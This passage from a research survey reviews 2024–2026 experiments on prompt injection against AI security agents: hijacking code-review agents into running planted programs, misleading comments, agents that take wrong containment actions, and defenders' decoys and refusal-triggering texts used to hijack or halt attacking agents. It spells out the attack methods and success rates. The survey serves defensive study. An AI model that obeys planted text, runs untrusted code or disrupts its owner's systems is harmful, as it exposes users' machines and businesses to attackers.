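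Defences that work by training have a different drawback. Zorz reports that agents hardened by standard methods can learn to abandon a task whenever the data looks suspicious, so an attacker who fails to hijack the agent can still stop its work. PIPETTE avoided this in at least one test, where the hardened model completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86 per cent for the original. Better resistance to injection therefore does not always make an agent less useful, although the test used a small model and a standard set of tasks.

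### "Friendly Fire" and agents that review code

Security agents that review outside code often have permission to run programs as well as read them. In July 2026, Milanov and Khlaaf of AI Now published "Friendly Fire", an attack on these agents that exploits this combination. They tested it on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both were standard installations on Linux with no added plug-ins.

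The researchers switched Claude Code to auto mode and Codex to its equivalent, auto-review. In these settings, a classifier approves many commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. Auto mode was optional at the time, but wunderwuzzi reports that Anthropic made it Claude Code's default in mid-August.

Milanov and Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of a real open-source library. The files made a malicious program look like part of the project's normal security checks. They contained no explicit command to the agent, which existing safeguards would probably have caught. When a user asked for a security test of the library, running the program looked like a sensible way to do it, so the agent ran it without asking. This let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

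Better detection of hidden commands might not be enough, because the planted text agreed with the user's request instead of contradicting it. A defence that checks whether each action serves the user's purpose, as PIPETTE does, could also have trouble, since running a project's security checks appears to serve the purpose of a security test.

The researchers developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 reported that the added files were not part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 reported that the program did not match the code it supposedly came from, but both still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither model found them.

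The experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Milanov and Khlaaf write that they repeated it "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate. They stopped once their code was running, so they did not show that an attacker could leave a sandbox or reach other machines. They contacted Anthropic and OpenAI and offered to help them reproduce the attack, although it fell outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws. The brief mentions no reply from either company.

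*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes a similar attack on a newer model, Fable 5. veganmosfet asked the agent to summarise a project that contained only a simple description file. The attack could lead the agent to run untrusted code without asking, but in two of ten runs the agent inspected the code more carefully and refused to run it, and in four runs safety classifiers triggered. veganmosfet concluded that Fable 5 was probably more robust than Opus 4.8.

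AI Now draws a much broader conclusion from its experiment. It argues that developers can't fix the flaw within the model, because language models don't separate data from instructions. It advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. More specifically, it says no agent should read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if people use its output for security decisions. It also doubts that human approval would help, since tired or inexpert users would approve actions they should reject.

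The advice about running code follows from the experiment. Letting an agent inspect a stranger's library on a machine with the company's passwords is a serious risk, whatever the agent's average hijack rate. The wider advice is harder to justify. The last condition would rule out every AI code reviewer, including one that only reads files in isolation and writes a report, because somebody will use the report to decide whether the code is safe. Milanov and Khlaaf did not test such a reviewer. An agent that is open to attack could also prevent more break-ins than it causes, but they did not compare the agents with the alternatives, which include human reviewers who also run unfamiliar code and companies that install libraries without any review.

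### Misleading comments in code

An AI reviewer that can't run anything may still reach the wrong verdict. Comments are notes that programmers write in code for human readers, and they don't change what the code does. An attacker can use them to tell an AI reviewer that the code is harmless. Two studies from 2026 tested whether this works, and their results appear to conflict.

Cloudforce One, Cloudflare's threat intelligence team, published its *Threat report* in April 2026, after real scripts with such comments were discovered. The team tested seven unnamed models on 100 scripts that customers had run on Cloudflare's servers and that it had confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing, and most of the others hid the origin of internet traffic. The team inserted between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments at random places in each script and asked the models for a verdict,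 making 18,400 calls in all.

Without added comments, the models detected 67.3 per cent of the scripts. Detection fell to 53.3 per cent when comments made up less than 1 per cent of the file, and rose to 98.9 per cent when they made up more than half. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can lead a model towards the wrong verdict, while a large number reveal the attack.

File size offers another explanation. Suppose somebody adds 6 kilobytes of comments to two scripts. The comments make up about 6 per cent of the result if the script is 100 kilobytes long, but only 0.2 per cent if it is 3 megabytes long. The group with less than 1 per cent of comments therefore contains a disproportionate number of large files, and the models did badly on large files even when nobody had added any comments:

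| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected with no added comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

These figures from Cloudflare allow a fairer comparison that keeps the mix of file sizes the same. Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives a detection rate of 66.8 per cent with no added comments, 65.1 per cent with one and 66.9 per cent with twenty. On average, a small number of comments made almost no difference. File size alone would explain the fall to 53.3 per cent if files over 3 megabytes made up about half of that group, compared with a third of all the scripts.

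The high figure at the other end has a similar explanation. Comments can make up most of a file only if the original script is short, and the models already detected 94 per cent or more of short scripts. Heavy commenting may have raised suspicion further, but its effect was much smaller than the rise from 67 to 99 per cent suggests.

Comments may still have some effect. In the files over 3 megabytes, detection fell from 17.6 to 12.3 per cent when the team added twenty comments, a difference of about a dozen verdicts in roughly 230. Across all the scripts, one of the cheaper models fell from 90 to 67 per cent detection, while another rose from 65 to 75 per cent. File size can't explain these changes, because the team gave each model the same scripts before and after adding comments. An attacker who knew which model a company used might therefore benefit from comments, even though the average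 attacker would not.

Large files hid malicious code much better. No model could read more than about 2.8 megabytes of text at once, so every model missed part of the biggest files. Cloudflare says the models also overlooked malicious code that did fit, when thousands of lines from ordinary software libraries surrounded it. An attacker who buries code this way doesn't have to hijack the model or even deceive it with words.

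Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, used much shorter files: 100 code samples, typically 15 to 60 lines long, each with one known security flaw. Eight models reviewed the samples with no comments in the code and with several kinds of comment added, in 9,366 evaluations. The main hostile comments claimed that a security team had already approved the code or that another system made the flaw harmless.

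These comments changed detection rates by between −5 and +5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Thornton had each model review the same samples with and without the comments. For GPT-5.2, the comments turned three detections into misses and two misses into detections. For the weakest model, they turned 12 detections into misses and 17 misses into detections. These changes look more like chance than successful deception because they were roughly balanced between the two directions.

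The study could have missed a small effect. Thornton calculates that a ten-point drop would almost certainly have shown up. But if comments had hidden five flaws in 100 and revealed none, the p-value would have been 0.063, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Thornton also wrote the comments only once and did not revise them after seeing which ones failed. Under the standard instructions, they caused 14 misses in 11 samples, and one comment misled three models. A real attacker who could test comments in advance would keep the ones that worked.

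The two studies mostly agree once you account for their differences. In a file of 15 to 60 lines, even a short comment makes up several per cent of the text, so Thornton's samples fall outside the range in which Cloudflare saw detection drop. The models in Thornton's study could also see each whole sample. The tasks differ too. A model can check whether a database query is safe by reading it, but checking a claim that a script has a legitimate purpose is harder because the same code that redirects traffic may serve an honest customer or a criminal.

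Neither study included harmless code. A model that called every file dangerous would have scored 100 per cent in both, so the results don't show how often a reviewer that resists deception would also reject harmless code.

The studies give conflicting advice about removing comments before the review. Cloudflare calls this trivial and highly effective. In Thornton's tests, one weaker model detected 93 per cent of flaws with the hostile comments in place and 89 per cent after Thornton removed all comments, perhaps because comments also help a model to understand code. Two stronger models did slightly better without them. Thornton had more success giving the model a conventional code scanner's warnings to check, which raised detection to 96.9 per cent. That figure is probably optimistic, because Thornton had already confirmed that such scanners could detect every flaw in the samples.

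### Provoking an agent into harming its owner

Containment is action a security agent takes to stop an intruder, such as disconnecting a machine, blocking a website or resetting an employee's account. If the agent acts against the wrong target, it interrupts the owner's business instead.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates attacks to measure how well defending agents choose their actions. In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The attacker is a language model restricted to a fixed sequence of stages. The defending agent reads logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain prompt injections, and has 15 steps to investigate, contain the attack and report. Barnes scored each agent on its actions, not on its written report.

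Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode, and in 82.5 per cent of them at least one action hit the wrong target. The share of episodes with a wrong action was 65 per cent for DeepSeek 3.2, 57.5 per cent for Gemini 3 and 45 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the four models, there were roughly four wrong actions for every ten correct ones.

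All the models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against uninvolved machines and accounts. Only 38 to 54 per cent of containment actions came after the agent had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target.

Barnes separately counted hijacks, which were actions aimed at names that appeared only in the injected text. Crude injections succeeded in 0 to 7 per cent of cases. Injections that fitted the incident and used the language of security work succeeded in 15 to 25 per cent. As in "Friendly Fire", text that resembled the agent's normal work was more effective than an obvious command.

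Wrong containment was much more common than hijacking, which makes Lohn's warning about deceived security agents more pressing. An intruder might only have to create alarming evidence, such as a burst of failed logins that appears to come from the payroll server, to get the agent to disconnect that server. The agent would be following its owner's instructions, so a detector that looks for injected instructions might find nothing.

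OpenSec's results can't separate the wrong actions the attacker provoked from those the agents would have taken anyway, because Barnes ran no scenarios without injections. A researcher would have to run the same incidents with and without the attacker's false evidence to measure the difference. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the agents to act. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful.

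An agent can also fail by not completing its task. When Cloudflare's team added 1,000 or more comments to a script, some of the strongest models returned garbled answers or refusals instead of a verdict. If a company's software blocks a script only after a clear verdict of "malicious", a missing verdict lets the script through. Similarly, if a hardened agent abandons suspicious tasks, an attacker could make the evidence of an intrusion look suspicious enough to stop the investigation.

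Owners can reduce the harm from hasty action by requiring trustworthy evidence before containment, but this delays their response. GPT-5.2 first acted at about step four on average, before the simulated attacker had begun to move between machines. Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step eleven and made fewer mistakes, but the delay gave the attacker more time to advance. In 37.5 per cent of episodes, Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action.

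## Experiments that hijack or halt attacking agents

An attacking agent has to read its target's replies to choose its next step, so a defender can write part of what the agent reads. Defenders also have a good idea of what the agent will look for, because almost every intruder wants passwords, security flaws and valuable files. They can put text where an intruder would look for these and expect the agent to find it. Somebody trying to hijack a company's mail agent has to guess what its owner uses it for. Since 2024, researchers have used planted text to hijack attacking agents or make them stop.

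### Mantis

Two teams independently built decoys containing prompt injections in late 2024, according to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026). One team used the injections to make AI attackers reveal themselves. The other built Mantis, a system that used them to make the attackers sabotage their own work (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, 2024).

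Mantis runs alongside the services it protects and adds a decoy, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a web login page with a deliberate flaw. It waits to act until a visitor exploits the decoy, because anyone who does so probably means harm and because the researchers found that an agent is easier to steer once its attack has made some progress. Mantis then adds an instruction to the decoy's next reply, formatted so that terminals and browsers don't display it. The instruction worked better when it looked like the last step of the attack than when it told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

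The instruction can have either of two aims. The first is to stall the agent by sending it into a fake file system, which creates new folders with tempting names whenever the agent opens one. In the tests, agents that entered it kept going deeper without turning back. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at each level, which raises the bill for an operator who pays a model provider by the amount of text.

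The second aim is to reach the attacker's machine. The instruction leads the agent to run a program that connects its computer to the defender's and lets the defender control it. Striking back like this may be illegal, and it achieves little if the attacker has isolated the agent from anything valuable.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese tested Mantis against three open-source attacking agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attacked three practice machines that the training site HackTheBox rates as very easy. The researchers chose easy machines because agents often failed on harder ones even without a defence. Each machine held a secret file, and an agent won if it retrieved the file within 30 rounds. Mantis won only if the agent failed to retrieve the file and also did what the planted text was meant to make it do.

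Without Mantis, the agents retrieved the file in 134 of 150 runs. The researchers then tested Mantis in 45 combinations of agent, model, machine, decoy and aim, with ten runs of each. The agents' success rate fell below 3 per cent, and Mantis achieved its aim about 95 per cent of the time. Nearly every agent that read Mantis's instruction obeyed it. When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent had bungled its attack on the decoy and moved on to a real service, so it never received the instruction.

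### Tricks that don't need an injection

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a USENIX Security paper, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tried a wider range of methods. They describe six strategies and 15 techniques, most of which don't rely on prompt injection. Cloaking hides real assets behind misleading information. Honey-tokens are planted details, such as passwords, that expose an attacking agent that uses them. Traps stall or confuse the agent, for example by leading it into a loop, and some get it to run untrusted code.

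Many of these techniques exploit differences in how models and people read. For instance, a planted password can contain control characters that change how it looks on a screen. A person copies what the screen shows, while a model may copy the underlying characters, so defenders can tell from the next login attempt whether the intruder is a person or a model. Other techniques fill the model's limited memory with false leads.

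Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report that they protected 11 deliberately vulnerable machines with a 100 per cent success rate, without knowing which model or tool was attacking. But if each machine counts as one trial, 11 successes out of 11 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 24 per cent.

These tricks mostly no longer work on newer models when defenders plant them as fixed text. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 of them from Mantis and "Cloak, Honey, Trap" and tested all 13 together against four 2026 models. Each model had three attempts to break into each of 15 web applications with real, critical flaws. The models succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application, both without any defence and with all 13 tricks in place, and no individual model's total changed.

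Eight of the tricks produced no visible reaction. With the other five, the agent took one or two extra actions before it went back to the real flaw. In one case, the planted text described a user account with a weak password in order to draw the agent into hours of guessing. The agent looked at the list of accounts, found no such user and moved on.

This was only a partial retest of Mantis, because Wang and colleagues planted their text in advance. Mantis delivers its instruction only after the agent has broken into a decoy, and its designers thought that timing important. Wang and colleagues were also making the case for their own system, whose decoys change as the agent explores. Without a defence, two of the four models managed only five break-ins out of 30, so the tricks could have made little difference to them. The finding rests mainly on Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3, which accounted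 for the other 24 break-ins.

But Mantis's lead designer reached a similar conclusion. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks are now "mostly ineffective" because current agents reliably recognise injected instructions. Mantis's 95 per cent figure therefore applies to the models of 2024 and is little guide to how well the same text would work for a defender today.

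A better injection might still work. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that share notes while they search for injections, and its strongest versions succeeded against even the most robust models. A defender could use a similar search to prepare text for an intruder's agent, but would have to finish before the intruder arrives and guess which model the agent will run on and what instructions its operator will have given it.

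### Filters and lures

An attacker can also filter the target's replies before they reach the model. The best evidence on such filters comes from penetration-testing tools, which security professionals use to break into systems with the owners' permission. Criminals can use the same tools. In *Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested one of them, CAI. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and Rynning had discovered and reported its vulnerability to prompt injection.

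The researchers set up web servers that returned hostile instructions and had CAI examine them. They tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each and hijacked the agent in 128 of 140 attempts (91.4 per cent), taking about 20 seconds on average. The success rate ranged from 70 per cent, when they disguised the instructions as comments or documentation, to 100 per cent for the most direct commands. In one demonstration, CAI labelled the server's reply as data to stop the model from obeying it, but the model still followed the instructions.

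Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added four layers of protection. They ran the agent in an isolated environment, screened replies for suspicious patterns, blocked it from saving certain kinds of script, and checked both its input and its commands. None of the 140 attacks succeeded after that. The checks added only about 12 milliseconds of delay, so an attacker could use them with little slowdown.

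However, one of the filters looked for a phrase that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning had used in their own attacks. The filters stopped those attacks in all 140 attempts, but a defender who worded the text differently might get past them. The researchers call the protection fragile because each new ability a model gains may open a way around it.

Filters that look for injected instructions also fail against attacks that contain none. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues built decoys that offered an intruder something valuable, such as a file of encrypted passwords, next to the only program that could open it. Agents usually inspected the program before running it and found no malicious code, because there was none. But the program had a bug of the kind that honest developers make, and opening the password file triggered it and gave the researchers control.

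The researchers tried three such decoys on ten penetration-testing tools, each tested with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent ran the program in 176 of 180 runs (97.8 per cent). In the other four, the model refused to start the penetration test, so every agent that started the test ran the program. The compromised tools included CAI, although the researchers had assumed that its optional protections against injection were switched on.

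Current models, whether used by attackers or defenders, recognise most crude commands but are much worse at recognising a trap that fits their task, as "Friendly Fire" also showed.

The 97.8 per cent is probably higher than a defender could expect in practice. The agent had nothing to attack except the decoy, and it had up to 70 turns to find the file. In a company's network, the agent might never come across the decoy, or might reach the real passwords first.

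### What an attacker loses when a hijack works

Running a program inside an agent's working environment may not seriously harm the agent's operator. Most of the 12 tools that Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues examined run their commands in a container, a kind of sandbox. But the researchers found a way to steal passwords, access keys or records from 11 of them. They reached the operator's own machine or its network through 10, including three that had no container.

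One tool, RedAmon, stored records of every user's past operations where a hijacked agent could read them. The records included target names and any passwords users had typed into the chat.

These losses come from careless design, and attackers can avoid most of them. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues recommend that developers assume the agent will be hijacked, run its commands in a separate container that holds no secrets and has as few privileges as possible, and keep keys and records elsewhere. The same isolation protects defenders' agents, but it may hinder an attacker less, because an attacking agent can do most of its work with hacking tools and a connection to the target. The isolation is still imperfect, because some hacking tools need low-level control of the network, which makes a container easier to escape.

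### Strings that trigger a refusal

Defenders may not need to control an attacking agent if they can make it stop. AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and some also filter the models' inputs or outputs. *Context Bombs* (2026) reports how the security company Tracebit tested, in July 2026, whether short texts on forbidden subjects could trigger these safeguards during an attack. Tracebit sells decoys and has since added the technique to its product, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

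Tracebit built an imitation corporate account on Amazon's cloud service, with about 300 resources and ten deliberate attack routes. It gave each agent a low-level login and told it to explore the account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. The account contained no decoys in some runs, and in the others Tracebit added one decoy password whose value was a forbidden text.

| Outcome | Without the text | With the text |
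|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access, average of five models | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold, average | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack route completed, average | 91% | 15% |
| Administrator access, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 0% |
| Administrator access, GLM 5.2 | 64% | 6% |
| At least one route, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 0% |
| At least one route, DeepSeek 4 Pro | 100% | 13% |
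| At least one route, Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 22% |

Tracebit scored 152 runs but doesn't report how many included the text. An even split would give about 15 runs per model in each condition. The percentages fit this estimate, since 93 per cent requires at least 14 runs and 6 per cent at least 16. If Opus 4.8 had 15 runs with the text, its zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18 per cent, which is still far below 93 per cent, so chance can't explain the drop.

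Tracebit also added the decoy and the forbidden text inside it at the same time, so an ordinary decoy might have distracted the agents too. A later Tracebit study makes this unlikely, though its models and scoring differed from those in July. In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit gave seven models an account that already contained ordinary decoys, and they achieved at least one of their objectives in 70 of 71 runs.

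Whether the text stops an agent depends heavily on its subject. Sensitive biological topics stopped the American models, and topics that are politically sensitive in China stopped the Chinese ones. Tracebit mostly avoided texts about hacking, reasoning that an agent that has reached the decoy has already shown it is willing to hack. Wang and colleagues' results support this choice. One of their 13 tricks, a notice that penetration testing was prohibited, was meant to make the model refuse but prevented no break-ins.

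A text that makes a model refuse when used alone as the prompt often fails during an attack, because by then the model has read tens of thousands of words of other material. Tracebit therefore tried many candidates on agents in a small simulated account and discarded most of them. The candidates often combined the forbidden topic with ordinary injection tricks to draw the model's attention to it. The full test used the remaining texts on models for which Tracebit had chosen the topic, so it shows what a defender can achieve against a known model.

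A real defender wouldn't know which model the attacker's agent was using, but could plant several texts or try to identify the model. *Say Shibboleth* describes decoy services that hand over a password only after an intruder does something revealing, such as writing a short explanation of a change. Using these responses and the name the agent gave for its model, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. They did the analysis afterwards, so it would help mainly against an attacker who comes back.

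Like any planted instruction, the same text could also affect the defender's own agents, so Tracebit suggests choosing texts that halt only models the defender doesn't use. Malware authors had already tried this tactic against defenders. Tracebit cites a report by the security company Socket of malicious software packages containing text written to make AI analysis tools refuse to examine them.

### Attackers who remove the guardrails

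Attackers can get around refusals by using a model that doesn't refuse. Schneier (2026) raises this objection in *Prompt Injections for Defense* and expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own computers. Tracebit has not tested such models. It accessed the Chinese models through Chinese providers, and in its DeepSeek example, the run ended with an error message from the provider. An attacker who downloaded the same model would avoid any filter on the provider's servers, even without changing the model.

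An attacker who changes models may have to settle for a less capable one. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most capable attackers in Tracebit's clean account, and nobody outside their developers can download them and remove their safeguards. An attacker who wants a model without safeguards has to choose one that can be downloaded, or find a way to trick a guarded one.

Few companies would switch from a supported commercial model to one with its safeguards stripped out, and an exemption for security work may not help. Anthropic had exempted Tracebit from its restrictions on hacking with Opus 4.8, but text about biology still stopped the model every time. Text that triggers refusals could therefore remain useful against security agents after serious attackers have moved to models that ignore it.

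A commenter on Schneier's post suggested that models without guardrails might be easier to hijack and could give away their operators' secrets. This is plausible because a model often resists an injection by refusing to follow the injected text, and retraining it to refuse less could weaken that resistance. But resisting an injection also depends on working out whose instructions to follow. That skill is different from recognising forbidden subjects, so it might survive the retraining.

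None of these experiments measured whether removing a model's refusals makes it more vulnerable to injections. A simple test would be to remove the refusals from one copy of a publicly downloadable model and run the same injections against that copy and an unmodified one. Until somebody does this, it isn't known whether an attacker who removes refusals to escape Tracebit's text becomes more vulnerable to something like Mantis.

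### Attackers who watch their agents

In all of these experiments, the agents worked alone. PentestGPT, one of the three attacking agents in the Mantis experiments, originally suggested steps for a person to carry out, so the researchers had to add software that carried them out automatically. A person would probably have noticed that a file system with endless folders was fake, and might have questioned an instruction to download and run an unknown program.

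Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese accept that attackers could respond by supervising their agents, but argue that this would still help defenders, because an attacker who needs a person to watch every agent can't run nearly as many. How much it helps depends on how closely the person has to watch. In the espionage case that Anthropic disclosed, the operators approved a few important decisions in a campaign against 30 organisations. Someone supervising agents that way could miss a hijack that happens between two approvals.

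A halted agent is easier to notice than a hijacked one. Another commenter on Schneier's post predicted that attackers would notice that their agents had stopped, read the logs and add a filter. The operator could also restart the agent and tell it to leave that password alone. Tracebit's runs ended when the agent stopped making progress, so they don't show how well a second attempt would go.

By then, though, the defender has received an alert. No agent in Tracebit's July test completed an attack route without setting one off. *Context bombs* (2026), by Cox, who works for Tracebit, reports that in the company's earlier tests the best models took their first critical action within 14 minutes on average, and an ordinary decoy warned defenders about eight minutes before that. A refusal adds to those eight minutes however long the operator takes to restart the agent. That could be hours if the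 operator is asleep, or seconds if software restarts the agent with a different model.

Operators can also prepare their agents for decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that attacking agents identified decoy systems 19 per cent of the time without help, and 97 per cent of the time when their instructions listed the signs to look for.

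## Experiments with decoys and attackers that learn to spot them

A decoy can mislead an attacking agent without containing any instructions. Suppose a defender plants a file containing a database's address and password. A filter that looks for injected instructions has nothing to detect in the file. An agent that finds it tries the password because its operator told it to get into the database, and the login attempt reveals the intruder.

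Decoys may therefore keep working after developers have made models better at resisting prompt injection. An agent can resist an injection just by recognising that an instruction didn't come from its operator, but to resist a decoy it has to work out whether a claim about somebody else's network is true, using evidence that comes mostly from that network. It can still check some claims with little effort, and its operator can teach it what common decoys look like.

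Defenders use decoys both to detect intruders and to divert them from real systems. The evidence for detection is stronger.

### Agents that name a trap and attack it anyway

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 models the kind of material an intruder sees while exploring, such as file listings and web traffic, and asked which items the models would attack. The items included both real weaknesses and bait. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 47 people from an earlier study.

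The models attacked the traps 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. Recognising a trap made little difference. When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 98 per cent of traps and attacked 73 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10 per cent and attacked 68 per cent.

This was a questionnaire, so the models faced no penalty for choosing a trap. They also picked out 77.6 per cent of the real weaknesses, compared with 44 per cent for the people, so they may have chosen more of everything. That would help explain why decoys made people 22 per cent less likely to target a real weakness but had no statistically significant effect on the models. Horizon3.ai concludes that companies should use decoys to raise alarms and assume that the agent is still attacking the real systems.

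### Decoys beside a real weakness

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, watched agents attack a mock web service that had several decoys and a debugging page that leaked the key to its records. An agent running on a small model ignored all the decoys, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each of two kinds of decoy, so the experiment shows that an agent can bypass decoys but not how often it will.

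Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model, 20 in each of three conditions. With the leak in place, the agent exported the records every time. It never did so after Ghifiardi either removed the page or replaced the real key with a fake one and set the service to cut off anyone who used it. The fake key also exposed the agent in 19 of 20 sessions.

This result was almost inevitable, because the service had one deliberate weakness, and once that was fixed there was nothing left for a decoy to prevent. Companies also have weaknesses they don't know about, so a fairer test of whether decoys divert attackers would leave a real flaw open.

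In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) did this with a web application that had one page with a real flaw and one decoy page that ordinary visitors had no reason to open. When an agent opens the decoy, a language model writes replies that fit the real application and the agent's earlier requests. If the agent keeps probing, the replies become more encouraging and eventually say that access requires an API key, a secret code that identifies a user of an online service. The aim is to make the agent look up its own key and send it to the defender.

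The researchers tested eight attacking agents with two models each, running every combination three times. The agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs without a defence, 44 with a fixed decoy reply and 38 with AgentTrap. AgentTrap also captured a key in nine runs.

Two agents that ran on DeepSeek models, CAI and PentestAgent, accounted for all nine captured keys and six of the eight prevented break-ins. CAI's instructions told the model to check replies for malicious content, but it sent the key because the request looked like part of the exploit. The three agents that ran on Claude models never sent a key. According to the researchers, the models recognised the request as an attempt to steal it. A request for a key is similar to an instruction, so training against injections may have helped. Another agent, Strix, ran its hacking tools in a sandbox without access to the key, so it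 could not have revealed it even if its model had complied with the request.

### Decoys that grow during the attack

A different team, Wang and colleagues, built AgentSnare after fixed tricks failed in their tests. Most of the tricks were either unrelated to what the agent was trying at the time or easy for it to disprove.

AgentSnare adds hints to a website that lead an attacking agent to a fake maintenance login, which gives access to a simulated computer. When the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that suits the agent's line of attack. Ordinary software checks the new file against a record of everything the agent has already seen, saves it, and uses the saved version to answer later commands. For example, if the file names a database server, the agent will find a server with that name later.

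The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, another model wrote three possible replies, and the researchers simulated the attacker's reaction to each four times. They kept the reply most likely to hold the attacker's attention.

They then tested AgentSnare with the same 15 web applications and four models they had used to test the fixed tricks, leaving the real flaws reachable. Without a defence, the attackers had succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application. They succeeded in 19 with Cowrie, a widely used open-source honeypot, in 13 with HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to write its replies, and in none with AgentSnare.

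With AgentSnare running, the agents spent half of their actions inside the decoy. They claimed 724 times to have completed the attack, and 648 of those claims relied on evidence from the decoy.

The result appears to conflict with Horizon3.ai's finding that decoys don't divert models. One explanation is that the models in the questionnaire could choose both the decoy and the real weakness, while the agents facing AgentSnare had only 200 actions per run. An attacker allowed more actions might exhaust the decoy's leads and return to the real weakness. All the runs had the same limit, so the experiment can't show whether this would happen.

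Consistency between replies also mattered. In a separate test against another model, attackers broke into six of the 15 applications without a defence and none with AgentSnare. They broke into four when the researchers replaced the whole system with a larger commercial model that wrote each reply from scratch.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare protects a system only while the agent prefers the decoy. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) instead use decoys to identify an attacker, then send its later requests to a copy of the application.

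Before any attack, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to try. It doesn't know which flaw the attacker will use. A second agent uses the list to design decoy pages, fake passwords and hints that lead to them. Automated checks reject any decoy page whose address the real application already uses.

During an attack, a router at first passes each visitor's requests to the real application. It marks a visitor as suspect if they send a recognisable attack pattern or a burst of requests for missing pages. It confirms the visitor as an attacker if they open a decoy, use a fake password or send an attack pattern to one of the listed places. The router follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model.

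After confirmation, every new request goes to the copy, which has its own network and storage and a fake secret. If the agent then finds a working exploit, it breaks into the copy.

Roh and colleagues compared this system with no defence and with an enhanced version. The enhanced version had stricter rules for confirming attackers and used a language model to add new decoys to the copy once an attacker was confirmed. The two attackers were Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that real intruders have used, running on a DeepSeek model.

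| Attacker and tasks | Real applications compromised, no defence | With decoys and router | With enhanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers designed the decoys partly from observations of Opus 4.8 on the first 40 tasks, so the results for the 20 new tasks are a better guide to how the system would work elsewhere. Nine of the 40 ARTEX tasks had no valid run with the basic system. Across both sets, the basic system had valid runs on 30 tasks that ARTEX had completed without a defence. ARTEX completed none of them against the basic system, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6 per cent.

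ARTEX's exploits often still worked. With the basic system, it broke into the copy on 14 of the first 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The main danger is therefore that an attack reaches the real application before the router confirms the attacker. On the first set of tasks, the router typically confirmed ARTEX after six requests and 27 seconds. In two of the 31 valid runs, requests containing attack patterns reached the real application before confirmation, though none succeeded.

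The list of likely targets included the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. When the list missed it, the system depended on the agent trying a decoy or another listed place first, so an agent that went straight to the flaw could get in.

Roh and colleagues didn't test a router that blocks confirmed attackers instead of sending them to the copy. Blocking might protect the real application just as well, since the attacker's later requests wouldn't reach it in either case. An attacker sent to the copy may have less reason to return under a new identity than a blocked one, because the attack seems to be succeeding. The experiment treated all the attacker's traffic as coming from one visitor, so it didn't test whether changing identity would defeat the router.

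The decoys also gave the attacker false information. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and in five of those reports it correctly called another item a decoy. Those five reports resemble the questionnaire finding that recognising traps doesn't reliably change what a model does. Opus 4.8, by contrast, submitted no planted secrets in 80 runs.

### Legitimate users who touch decoys

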